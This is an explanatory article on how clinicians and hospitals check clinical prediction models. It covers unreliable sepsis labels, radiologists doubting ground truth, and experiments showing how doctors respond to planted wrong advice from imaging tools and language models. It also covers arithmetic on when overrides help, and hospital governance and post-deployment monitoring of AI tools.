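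Dutta and colleagues applied three definitions of sepsis to the same encounters and counted 5,832 cases by the Sepsis-3 definition, 3,881 by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's surveillance definition and 2,366 by a definition based on a federal quality measure. The surveillance definition requires sustained antibiotic treatment, so it excludes patients whose doctors stop the drugs early. At thresholds meant to balance sensitivity and specificity, PPV was 11.4%, 5.9% and 6.8% respectively, and the median warning time was 3.4, 1.4 and 4.5 hours. Even a nurse who recorded every alert would have to choose a definition of sepsis before she could count the false ones.

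Prasad and colleagues built a sepsis model from the records of 1,164 emergency patients. Of the patients they classed as septic, 1% had no lactate test, compared with 51% of the others. Much of that difference is appropriate, since doctors test the patients who look septic. Some of it may arise because untested septic patients were less likely to be classed as septic, but it's impossible to tell from the records how much each explanation contributes.

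Prasad and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by leaving test results out of the model. A version that used only age, sex and vital signs taken on arrival had an AUROC of 0.77 on held-out patients. Adding one item of medical history and the answers to three yes-or-no questions raised it to 0.83. Such a model could flag a patient before anyone ordered a test. But the researchers still scored it against criteria that depend on cultures and antibiotics, so they could not show that it found the patients doctors overlook.

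Audits for bias can fail in the same way. If doctors at a hospital recognise sepsis less often in one group of patients, the cases they miss are not counted in that group's total. The model can then appear equally accurate across groups even if it also misses the patients the doctors missed.

Chart review by doctors, which Wong and colleagues call the criterion standard, would catch some cases of sepsis that were missed during treatment. But the reviewers would still be relying on notes and tests from colleagues who had not suspected sepsis.

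### Experts who came to question the labels

AI developers use "ground truth" to mean their reference standard, the answers they treat as correct when they train a tool and when they measure its accuracy (*The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools*, MIT Sloan Management Review). *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) describes how experts at a large US hospital began to doubt those answers. For 11 months in 2019, the researchers followed 23 radiology managers, most of whom also read scans, while the managers assessed five AI tools.

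The five tools had impressive published results. One that estimated the age of children's bones from hand X-rays had an AUROC of 0.989 for telling normal from abnormal results. Another, which looked for cancer on mammograms, had an AUROC of 0.93, or 0.11 higher than radiologists. The managers checked who had supplied the correct answers and how experienced those people were. They were satisfied enough to try the tools on the hospital's own patients, but all five performed worse than they had hoped.

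A tool for outlining brain tumours made errors that were obvious as soon as the result appeared on the screen. It had included half the scalp and left out important parts of the tumour, and a manager called the result "atrocious". The managers then put up the outline that their own senior specialist had drawn to serve as the correct answer. They found patchy areas in that as well, and began to argue about where each of them would have drawn the edge. Their field has several standards for outlining tumours, which give different results.

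The other tools raised similar doubts. For bone age, the hospital had used the average of two senior radiologists' estimates as the correct answer, but one manager said she had no idea how closely such experts agreed with one another, or even with themselves. In the study of one breast tool, radiologists read mammograms without looking at the women's earlier images, so that they and the software would have the same information. In ordinary practice, radiologists regard skipping the earlier images as malpractice. Another manager pointed out that it can take at least a year to learn that a negative result was wrong, and the hospital's pilots of the breast tools had followed patients for three months at most.

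The managers based their decisions on more than the errors they had seen. They went ahead with the brain tumour tool, despite the problems with its outlines, because they considered the hospital's existing way of measuring tumours horrible. They also went ahead with the bone-age tool and with one that moved urgent chest X-rays up the queue, where a mistake would matter less because a radiologist would still read every image. The two breast cancer tools stalled. The software and the radiologist had each been wrong at times, and the managers could not work out whether the tools would do any good.

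Lebovitz and colleagues studied one hospital and describe the pilots mainly through the managers' accounts, so we cannot tell how much of the disappointment came from the tools and how much from unreliable labels. The managers, senior specialists with access to the developers' documents, seem to have been slow to question the labels. They asked how experts had produced them only after comparing the software's answers with their own, case by case.

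### Checking a result that comes without reasons

Radiologists at the same hospital were already using other AI tools in their daily work. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, observed 40 of them over ten months as they made more than 1,000 diagnoses, with and without AI. Three departments used tools that looked for lung cancer or breast cancer, or estimated bone age. In each department, radiologists were supposed to form an opinion before looking at the tool's result, which came without an explanation.

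These are good conditions for spotting errors because any disagreement is immediately visible. In all three departments, the tool and the radiologist disagreed in most of the cases the researchers observed. But the disagreement didn't show which of them was wrong. One doctor who often disagreed with the bone-age tool said, "Maybe it's just me and I don't know how to read bone ages."

Only the lung radiologists routinely investigated when the software marked a spot they had passed over. They zoomed in, changed the contrast, scrolled through the neighbouring images and looked at older scans. One radiologist checked three marked nodules he hadn't flagged, rejected one and added the other two to his report. The breast radiologists usually glanced at the marks and dismissed them. They were reading more than 100 patients' images a day, at under three minutes each, and after years of marks that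 seemed useless, they were convinced that checking was not worth the time.

The difference probably came more from what radiologists could check on the scans than from their general attitudes to AI, which Lebovitz and colleagues found were similar across the departments. A lung radiologist can follow a marked spot through a stack of images and see whether it continues as a blood vessel or stops, as a nodule does. The breast radiologists found it harder to decide whether an abnormality was malignant than to find it, and a mark on the image didn't help them decide. The bone-age tool produced only a number and a verdict of normal or abnormal. A sepsis score is more like the bone-age result than the marked lung nodule, because it gives the doctor no particular spot to examine.

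The breast radiologists may have been right to ignore the software's marks, or they may have missed cancers or called back healthy women as a result. The researchers could not tell because the hospital did not have enough follow-up on its patients. In one case, a radiologist asked a woman to return for more images because of an area that the software had not marked. A week later, a colleague read the new images and judged the area benign, which matched the software's apparent result, but only the woman's later health could show whether that was correct.

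## How often do clinicians catch wrong advice, and do their overrides help?

When researchers plant errors in a tool's advice, they can tell whether the clinician or the tool was right without waiting to see how patients fare. The results of these experiments vary widely. Radiologists shown wrong suggestions misgraded most of the mammograms, while intensive care doctors stopped more than four in five dangerous doses. Much of the difference seems to depend on whether the wrong advice resembled what a competent colleague might say.

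### Wrong diagnoses and wrong mammogram grades

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their X-rays and laboratory results, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Each assessed two patients unaided, three with predictions from an ordinary model, and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. According to Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over.

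Half of the clinicians also saw an explanation, a heat map of the X-ray showing which areas the model had relied on. Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without advice. The table shows how many percentage points the advice added to or subtracted from that figure.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Without explanations, the biased model did about four times as much harm as the ordinary one did good. If a model behaved like the biased one for one patient in five, its harm would cancel the benefit for the other four.

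Clinicians who saw heat maps explaining the biased model's output did only about 2 points better with that model than those who didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. The heat maps should have exposed the bias, because for patients over 80 they could highlight low bone density, which has nothing to do with pneumonia. Jabbour said a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. Explanations don't seem to add much to sound advice either. The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw an explanation.

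Radiologists did worse in another 2023 experiment. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, which the radiologists thought was from a new AI product but the researchers had chosen. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

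| Radiologists' experience | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misgraded more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong. Diagnostic Imaging reported that the researchers did not test the radiologists without AI, so it is unclear how many of those errors the suggestions caused. The grades were evidently hard to agree on, since radiologists departed from the correct one about a fifth of the time even when the AI suggested it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, cautions against applying the figures directly to practice, partly because the product was imaginary. Its 30% error rate was also high. A real tool that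 made fewer mistakes would do less damage overall, but radiologists might trust it more and miss a larger share of its mistakes.

In a study published in July 2026, ten readers assessed 60 mammograms unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial tool that marked suspicious areas, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. When the tool missed the cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at these images slightly less intently than they had unaided. But when the tool marked something harmless, the readers were less likely to recall the woman than they had been on their own, and specificity on those images rose from 21% to 39%.

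The readers therefore coped with the software's false marks, but were misled when it failed to mark a cancer. Few radiologists had mentioned this weakness when they complained about older mammography software. The study was a small pilot, and the researchers had chosen an unusually large number of cancers that the tool missed (14 out of 40). It shows that readers' sensitivity can drop when software overlooks a tumour, but not how often this would happen in a screening programme.

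### Dangerous doses in a simulated ward

Intensive care doctors were much better at catching unsafe treatment advice. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of 38 of them in a mock ward in London, with a mannequin as the patient, a working monitor and a paper chart. Each doctor saw six simulated patients with sepsis. For each one, they chose doses of fluid and noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw recommended doses on a screen and could change their own. The researchers had invented the recommendations and made two of the six unsafe by setting extreme doses, such as far more noradrenaline for a patient whose blood pressure was already high.

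The researchers asked the doctors whether they would stop each recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe ones. The abstract gives 92%, which also counts doctors who would not have stopped the recommendation but asked for a senior colleague's opinion. The 92% figure is generous, because doctors had wanted senior help with 40% of the patients before they saw any recommendation. That share rose to 57% after an unsafe recommendation, so the advice probably prompted some of the requests, but many of the doctors would have asked anyway.

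The doctors also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. One in three recommendations in the experiment was unsafe, so about 59% of the stops were justified. If a real system made an unsafe recommendation once in 100 cases, doctors who behaved the same way would stop far more safe recommendations than unsafe ones. In 10,000 cases, they would stop 83 of the 100 unsafe recommendations and 2,871 of the 9,900 safe ones, so only about one stop in 36 would be justified.

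Most of those unnecessary stops might do no harm, since the doctor would give a different reasonable dose. But they would make it hard for a hospital to learn anything from how many recommendations its doctors stopped.

The doctors did not seem to investigate the unsafe advice before rejecting it. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, analysed the 19 doctors whose eye movements the equipment could follow. Their gaze settled on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. The extra looks went to the recommendation, not the explanations beside it, although the group was too small to rule out a difference for the explanations. The doctors also did not go back to the patient's chart or monitor more often when the advice was unsafe. They probably recognised a bad dose by comparing it with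 the one they had just chosen.

The researcher playing the nurse also tried to change each doctor's mind about one unsafe recommendation. *Evaluating the Human Safety Net* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2023), an earlier account of the experiment, reports that this worked on two of the 38, both junior, who first rejected an unsafe recommendation and then agreed to let it go ahead.

### Why plausible errors get through

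Doctors disagree with one another, so a wrong recommendation stands out only if it differs from a doctor's own choice by more than a colleague's might. In the London simulation, before doctors saw any advice, their noradrenaline doses differed from the group's average by an average of 0.04 micrograms per kilogram per minute. The unsafe recommendations differed from the doses doctors finally gave by 0.30, more than seven times as much, so doctors could hardly have mistaken them for a colleague's preference.

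Doctors' fluid doses differed from the group's average by a mean of 217 millilitres an hour. If a tool had recommended 200 millilitres an hour too much, its error would have been within the usual variation between doctors, and few would have had grounds to stop it. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that using extreme doses may have inflated the share of unsafe advice that doctors caught.

The biased model's pneumonia predictions in the Jabbour experiment were the more ordinary kind of error. Many 80-year-olds with respiratory failure do have pneumonia, so the prediction was a reasonable guess even when it was wrong, and clinicians had to weigh the whole case again to check it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, reports that people defer to software more as its output becomes harder to verify.

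The two experiments also differed in ways unrelated to plausibility. The intensive care doctors had to choose a dose before seeing the advice, and the researchers told them that nobody had yet tested the system on current patients. Both differences probably made the doctors more willing to reject the advice. Hospitals can also have clinicians record an opinion before the software shows its advice, but that takes time, and someone has to make sure they do it.

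### Mistakes by language models

Researchers have recently run experiments in which they planted errors in the advice of large language models, which doctors increasingly consult about diagnoses. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations on three of the patients.

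Those doctors scored 73.3% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the doctors whose recommendations were unaltered. If the errors lowered scores only on the three patients they concerned, the gap on those patients was about 23 points, twice the overall gap. The effect of reading a wrong recommendation may be larger still, because only about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. Training evidently did not fully protect the doctors from wrong advice, but the trial doesn't show whether it helped, since every participant had received it. The trial also doesn't show whether the flawed advice was worse than no advice.

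A warning beside the advice can prevent some of this damage. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a 2026 trial in which 72 doctors received ChatGPT's recommendations on six cases, with errors in three. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light showing how reliable its answer was in each case. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others, although the true benefit could have been anywhere between 1 and 14 points.

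The traffic light came from three other language models, so the doctors were partly relying on software to check software. This is sensible if the models make different mistakes. But the researchers had inserted the errors by hand, and other models may detect such errors more easily than those that language models make on their own and might share.

Citations can make a wrong answer look as if somebody has checked it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatologists and dermatology trainees from 21 countries to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. The doctors then saw a language model's answer with the sources it cited, judged whether the sources supported it, and gave a final answer. The wrong answers were real model errors rather than ones the researchers had planted.

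In 48 cases, the doctor was right at first and the model was wrong. The doctors kept the right answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no source supported the model's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought one did. Chanda and colleagues treat this apparent support as a safety risk. That seems right, though the numbers are small and they did not assign the support at random. Doctors who already found the model's answer convincing may have been more likely to think a source supported it.

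### Whether routine use weakens skill

Doctors can catch a tool's errors only if they can still do the work without it. The best-known evidence that they may lose this ability comes from four colonoscopy centres in Poland that began using AI to highlight possible polyps in late 2021. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the 795 examinations before and 22.4% of the 648 after. The drop is unlikely to be due to chance, and inexperience does not explain it, because each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

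Critics pointed to other changes over the same period. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London noted that the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, had risen from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. The study's figures partly support this explanation. In the 734 examinations with AI, the detection rate was 25.3%, also below the 28.4% that doctors had achieved before AI was introduced. Most trials have found that such tools raise detection, so if the rate fell even with AI, the patients or working conditions had probably changed too.

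Three months is also a short time to lose a skill developed over thousands of examinations. The doctors could instead have got used to waiting for the software to point something out, which would hurt their performance just as much but might wear off quickly. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to randomly assign some doctors to use AI for months and others to work without it, then test both groups unaided. The Polish study is weak evidence that clinicians are losing the ability to check AI, but it is a good reason to run that trial.

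### Overrides of medication alerts

Hospitals don't deliberately introduce errors into patients' care, so these experiments have no direct equivalent in ordinary practice. The closest evidence comes from medication alerts, which warn doctors when they order a drug that might be dangerous for the patient. Doctors can override the alerts, and the overrides are recorded, so reviewers can later check the patients' charts and judge whether each override was appropriate.

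In *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014) studied 157,483 alerts in the Boston area. Doctors overrode 53% of them. The researchers reviewed a sample of the overrides and judged 53% of those appropriate on average, though the share varied widely by type of alert.

| Type of alert | Share overridden | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
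|---|---|---|
| Patient's allergies | 77% | 92% |
| Drug or dose unsuitable for the patient's kidneys | 78% | 12% |

Doctors overrode the allergy and kidney alerts at similar rates, but they were nearly always right to override the allergy alerts and nearly always wrong to override the kidney alerts. A manager who looked only at override rates would have missed this difference. Allergy alerts may be easier for doctors to check, because patients can often say that they have taken a drug before without trouble. It is harder to tell from a conversation how slightly weak kidneys affect a dose.

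Overrides in intensive care were better on the whole. Adrian Wong and colleagues (2018), in *Prospective evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support over-rides in the intensive care unit*, examined 2,448 overrides and judged 82% appropriate. They found actual or potential harm from the drug after 16.5% of the inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7% of the appropriate ones. This gap suggests that the reviewers' judgments reflected real differences in safety, unless knowing about the harm influenced some of them.

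Medication alerts are a rough guide to how clinicians would review a prediction model. Most alerts follow fixed rules, and hospitals set them to fire readily, so doctors expect many to be unnecessary. The reviewers also looked only at alerts that doctors had overridden, so neither study would include a doctor who cancelled a useful drug because of a mistaken alert. The experiments on automation bias were designed to find such errors.

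### When an override helps

Suppose a model is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and clinicians review every case. They correct 50 of its 100 errors, but they also change 80 of its right answers to wrong ones. That leaves 900 + 50 − 80 = 870 right answers, so the patients would have done better without the review. If the clinicians had made only 30 right answers wrong, the total would have been 920.

In both versions the clinicians catch half of the model's errors, so a report that they caught 50 mistakes would sound impressive whether their review was useful or harmful. Overriding raises accuracy only if clinicians are right more often than the model in the cases they override. Even a doctor who would be right in only 800 of the 1,000 cases working alone could improve on the model by overriding it rarely and choosing those cases well.

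As a model gets more accurate, clinicians can wrongly override a smaller share of its right answers before their overrides do more harm than good, because there are fewer errors to correct and more right answers that they could override. The table assumes that clinicians catch half of the errors, however accurate the model is.

| Model's accuracy | Errors caught per 1,000 cases | Share of right answers that clinicians can spoil before doing net harm |
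|---|---|---|
| 70% | 150 | 21% |
| 90% | 50 | 5.6% |
| 97% | 15 | 1.5% |
| 99% | 5 | 0.5% |

A habit of overriding that suits a mediocre model can therefore become harmful when a hospital installs a better one, even if the clinicians' skill hasn't changed.

These calculations treat all errors as equally serious, but they seldom are, as the cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen showed. In the calculation based on the London simulation, clinicians would stop 35 safe doses for each unsafe one. That would be worthwhile if an extreme dose did more than 35 times as much harm as replacing one safe dose with another, and an extreme dose of noradrenaline easily could. Simply counting errors is a better guide when the choice is between two diagnoses that are equally dangerous to miss.

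### Doctors working with more accurate systems

Several studies have paired doctors with software that outperforms doctors working alone. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had professional radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, but seeing the patient's history did.

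Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own opinion. The radiologists also treated the predictions as an independent second opinion, although both opinions were based on the same image and the same shadow could make both wrong. Confident predictions helped, while uncertain ones did harm. The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists could learn to avoid these mistakes, it would usually be best to give each case either to the AI or to a radiologist, rather than to both.

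*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found a similar gap in a trial that gave 50 doctors up to six written cases and let some of them use a language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, doctors who could use the model had a median score of 76%, and those with only conventional resources scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors with conventional resources. The doctors had to question the model themselves and may never have seen the answer it gave the researchers, so the trial doesn't quite test overrides. It does show that giving doctors access to a better system may not be enough to improve their diagnoses.

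Later trials have had more favourable results for doctors working with AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises one by Everett and colleagues, published the same year, in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion before or after theirs. But the trial did not show that doctors and AI together did better than the AI alone.

Chanda and colleagues published counts for the 46 dermatologists and trainees, who gave 736 answers in total. We can use these counts to calculate how many of the model's errors the doctors corrected and how many of its right answers they overrode, which none of the results above show.

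| | Right answers (of 736) |
|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 521 (70.8%) |
| Doctors after seeing the model's answer | 608 (82.6%) |
| Model alone | 644 (87.5%) |

The researchers emphasise that the model's help raised the doctors' accuracy by nearly 12 points. But while the doctors corrected 31 of the model's errors, they gave wrong answers in 67 cases that the model had got right. When only one of them was right, it was the doctor less than a third of the time.

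Doctors overrode the model more wisely when they had checked its sources and found no support for its answer, but even then they were less likely than the model to be right. In those cases they kept 23 right answers when the model was wrong and 33 wrong answers when it was right. When they thought a source supported the model, they kept 8 right answers and 28 wrong ones.

The setting favoured the model. Multiple-choice questions contain everything needed to answer them, and the doctors could not examine a patient or ask about anything the question left out. Agarwal and colleagues' finding that clinical histories improved radiologists' accuracy suggests that such information matters. The questions also came from public collections that may have been in the model's training data. In a clinic, the doctors would probably have corrected more of the model's errors. But to match its accuracy while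 losing the same 67 right answers, they would have had to correct more than twice as many, and nobody has shown that they would.

Experiments outside medicine follow a similar pattern. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when the people were more accurate than the AI, and to do worse than the AI when the AI was more accurate, possibly because people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the software.

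### The case for restricting overrides and the case for keeping them

If clinicians' overrides introduce more errors than they correct, a hospital could let the model decide the cases where its confidence is high and send clinicians only the rest. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* compared ways of dividing the work on chest X-rays from patients with suspected acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung injury. The AI alone was right about 84.7% of the X-rays, and physicians alone about 80.8%. Accuracy was 86.9% when the AI went first and physicians took the cases it was uncertain about, compared with 82.4% when physicians went first and used the AI if they were unsure. Having the AI go first meant it could decide up to 79% of the cases, which gave physicians more time for the hard ones.

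This approach depends on the model having low confidence when it is likely to be wrong. The biased model in the Jabbour experiment would have had high confidence that an 80-year-old had pneumonia, so no clinician would have reviewed the case. A model can also become less accurate without its confidence falling if the patient population changes, as it did in the first months of covid.

Overrides are useful as a safeguard against that kind of change. While the model is right 90% of the time, the clinicians who catch half of its errors and spoil 80 of every 900 right answers cause a net loss of 30 right answers in every 1,000 cases. If its accuracy falls to 70% and they keep overriding at the same rates, they correct 150 errors and spoil about 62 right answers, for a net gain of 88. The model would have to be at the lower accuracy about a quarter of the time for the gains from review to equal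 the losses. This estimate is probably too favourable to review, because it assumes that clinicians would also catch half of the new errors, which is unlikely if the errors are plausible.

Removing the override can also harm patients directly. *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) tested an alert that made it very hard to prescribe the blood thinner warfarin together with a common antibiotic, a combination that can cause serious bleeding. As intended, doctors gave up the order more often with the alert (57% of the time) than without it (14%). But the researchers stopped the trial early because four patients who needed one of the drugs had received it late. The alert was usually right about the danger, but it could not identify patients who needed the treatment anyway.

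Hospitals can set different override rules for different kinds of advice. For every 100 kidney alerts in the Boston study, doctors overrode 78, and only about 9 of those overrides were appropriate. For every 100 allergy alerts, they overrode 77, about 71 of them appropriately. Requiring a pharmacist's agreement before a doctor could override a kidney alert would have delayed a few patients and might have prevented dozens of mistakes. The same requirement for allergy alerts would mostly have wasted the pharmacist's time.

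## What turns a clinician's doubt into a finding?

In the Boston study of medication alerts, researchers found that overriding kidney alerts was usually a mistake, but only after they had collected the overrides and judged each one. No doctor in the study could have learned this from their own patients. A complaint about a prediction model needs the same kind of work before it can show that the model is at fault.

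Staff first need a way to report their doubts. Somebody has to gather the reports and count the alerts, and an analyst has to compare the model's scores with what happened to the patients. Other hospitals learn of the result only if the analyst is free to publish it. Finally, a person or committee needs the authority to change the alert threshold or switch the model off. Michigan's hospital went almost straight from the first step to the last when it paused its sepsis alerts. The pause relieved the nurses but left open whether the model had become less accurate.

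### Where the process breaks down

Some doubts never reach anyone who could act on them. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 letter by Finlayson and colleagues, recommends that hospitals make it easy to report a concern and then tell whoever reported it what happened. Hospitals could easily neglect the second step, and a nurse who hears nothing back after reporting three strange alerts will probably stop reporting them.

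Checking the reports takes time, and hospitals have many tools to check. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) analysed a 2025 survey that listed 16 uses of AI, from predicting sepsis to writing discharge summaries. Hospitals that used AI reported an average of nine. Those with tools from their record vendor reported about 2.5 more uses than similar hospitals without them, so buying from the vendor is convenient but adds to the work of checking.

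Testing a clinician's doubt requires the model's scores and the patients' outcomes, but not the formula. The Michigan researchers could test a proprietary model because their hospital had both. Doctors who doubt nH Predict have only their patients' outcomes, because the insurer holds the forecasts. Secrecy about the formula matters more once a model has done badly in a test and the hospital wants to know why. The Paragon Health Institute, a think tank, has proposed regularly retesting AI devices without showing hospitals the maker's code or makers the patients' data. Devices that proved stable would be tested less often.

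Contracts can stop a hospital from publishing what it finds. Some vendors of electronic health records used to bar customers from discussing faults in public. A 2020 federal rule limited such clauses for certified record systems, protecting what customers say about usability, security and their own experience. The rule did not cover every company that sells prediction software, so a hospital buying from a smaller firm would be wise to check the contract before signing.

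By the time a hospital has evidence about a model, it may already depend on it, as the four health systems that tested Epic's second sepsis model did. A hospital could make the later decision easier by agreeing, before it buys a model, which results would lead it to switch the model off. Otherwise, the people who judge the results may be the ones who chose the model.

### Dividing the work between the ward and the committee

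Finlayson and colleagues give a checklist of 14 questions about changes that could make a model unreliable. For each question, they divide the work between frontline clinicians and the governance committee that oversees the hospital's AI tools. Four of the changes show how this division works.

| Change | Frontline clinicians | Governance committee |
|---|---|---|
| New or updated record software | Report models that behave differently after the update | Check beforehand that the model will still receive the right data, then watch its inputs and outputs |
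| Unfamiliar patients | Report groups that their service seldom treats | Measure the model's accuracy for those groups |
| New clinical habits, such as a standard set of orders | Report small changes in practice | Ask department heads about large changes and monitor for their effects |
| A new disease | Report models it may affect | Monitor accuracy, and switch the model off for a time if necessary |

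In a supplement to the letter, Finlayson and colleagues describe a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from laboratory tests and vital signs. Its performance fell suddenly when the hospital changed its data software, because the new system recorded identical measurements slightly differently. No doctor could have seen that by examining patients, but a nurse who noticed odd scores on the Monday after the change could have told the committee where to look.

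The supplement also cites a study in which the time a doctor ordered a test was more useful for prediction than the result, for up to 86% of laboratory tests. If a hospital adds one of those tests to a standard set of orders, the software may rate every patient who gets the set as sicker. Clinicians would know about the change before any analyst did.

Clinicians are well placed to report changes like these. Under the checklist, they should also report when a model begins to overstate or understate risk systematically, which is much harder. A single ward may need dozens of cases to detect even a twofold error. The committee should do this instead, since it can combine data from every ward. The letter contains no evidence that hospitals using the checklist find faults sooner.

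### How many hospitals test their models

Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 national survey. About 65% of US hospitals used predictive models, and 61% of those had tested the models for accuracy on their own patients, according to MedTech Dive. Of the hospitals using models, 44% had tested them for bias. Chang and colleagues got nearly the same figures from the 2023 survey and also reported figures for 2024.

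| Share of hospitals using predictive models that checked all or most of them | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| For accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| For bias | 44% | 57% |
| Through monitoring after the model went live | Not asked | 58% |

Testing has become more common, and testing for bias rose sharply in a single year. However, 15% of the hospitals in 2024 said they didn't know whether anyone had evaluated their models for accuracy, and 21% didn't know about bias. The survey usually went to the chief information officer or whoever knew most about the hospital's technology. If that person doesn't know whether a test took place, a nurse with a complaint may struggle to find out. Richwine and colleagues found that 69% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2025, but they did not report how many had tested it.

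Hospitals often divide responsibility for the tests. In 2024, 66% of surveyed hospitals had a committee or task force for predictive AI, 60% held department leaders accountable, and 74% named more than one responsible party. Chang and colleagues compare this to banking, where operating staff, risk managers and internal auditors each check the models. Having several reviewers is useful if each has a distinct job, but it can also lead each to assume that someone else is checking. The survey doesn't show which outcome is more common.

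### Running a model silently

The safest time to find a fault is before anyone acts on the scores. In a silent run, the hospital connects the model to its live records and stores every score, but hides them from the staff who treat patients. Once the outcomes are known, analysts identify the patients who had the condition and calculate sensitivity, PPV and warning time at several thresholds. They can also count how many alerts each ward would have received per shift.

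A test on old records can give the same measures of accuracy but miss practical faults. An old record contains every laboratory result, including those that reached the computer hours after the doctor needed them. The 2026 editorial *Translating machine learning innovations into clinical practice* points out that retrospective tests can't show whether a model's inputs will be available when it has to make a prediction. Few of the studies the editorial introduces had reached a silent run.

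A hospital would need about 370 patients with sepsis to measure a sensitivity of about 60% to within five percentage points. Michigan's hospital would see that many in about six weeks. If sepsis were equally common at a hospital that admits five patients a day, that hospital would need nearly three years. Chang and colleagues found that small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to report local tests. Lack of money and staff may explain much of the difference, but some of these hospitals also have too few patients to get a precise result on their own.

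### Why success can look like failure

After a model goes live, the hospital can count its alerts every day without knowing any patient outcomes. A sudden rise like the one in spring 2020 would show up within a week or two. The count can't show whether the extra alerts are right, and a model can become less accurate while producing the usual number of alerts.

Measuring a model's accuracy requires waiting for outcomes, sometimes for months. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests using an outcome that is known sooner as an early warning. If a model predicts survival to 30 days, analysts can check how well its scores predict survival to five days, and investigate if those predictions become less accurate.

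A more serious difficulty is that staff treat the patients the model flags. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) explains that successful treatment can prevent the event the model predicted, so a correct alert looks like a false one. The model therefore appears less accurate as its alerts protect patients better.

In the invented group of 1,000 patients from the first section, 70 have "the condition", which here means they will collapse unless someone treats them. The model flags 42 of them, along with 93 patients who were never in danger. Staff respond to the alerts and prevent 21 of the 42 collapses.

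| | Without treatment prompted by the alerts | As the hospital's records show it |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who collapse | 42 | 21 |
| Unflagged patients who collapse | 28 | 28 |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 43% |
| PPV | 31% | 16% |

The model works as well as before, and 21 people are better off because of it. A committee that looked only at the last column might switch it off. If staff had prevented all 42 collapses, the model's measured sensitivity would have been zero.

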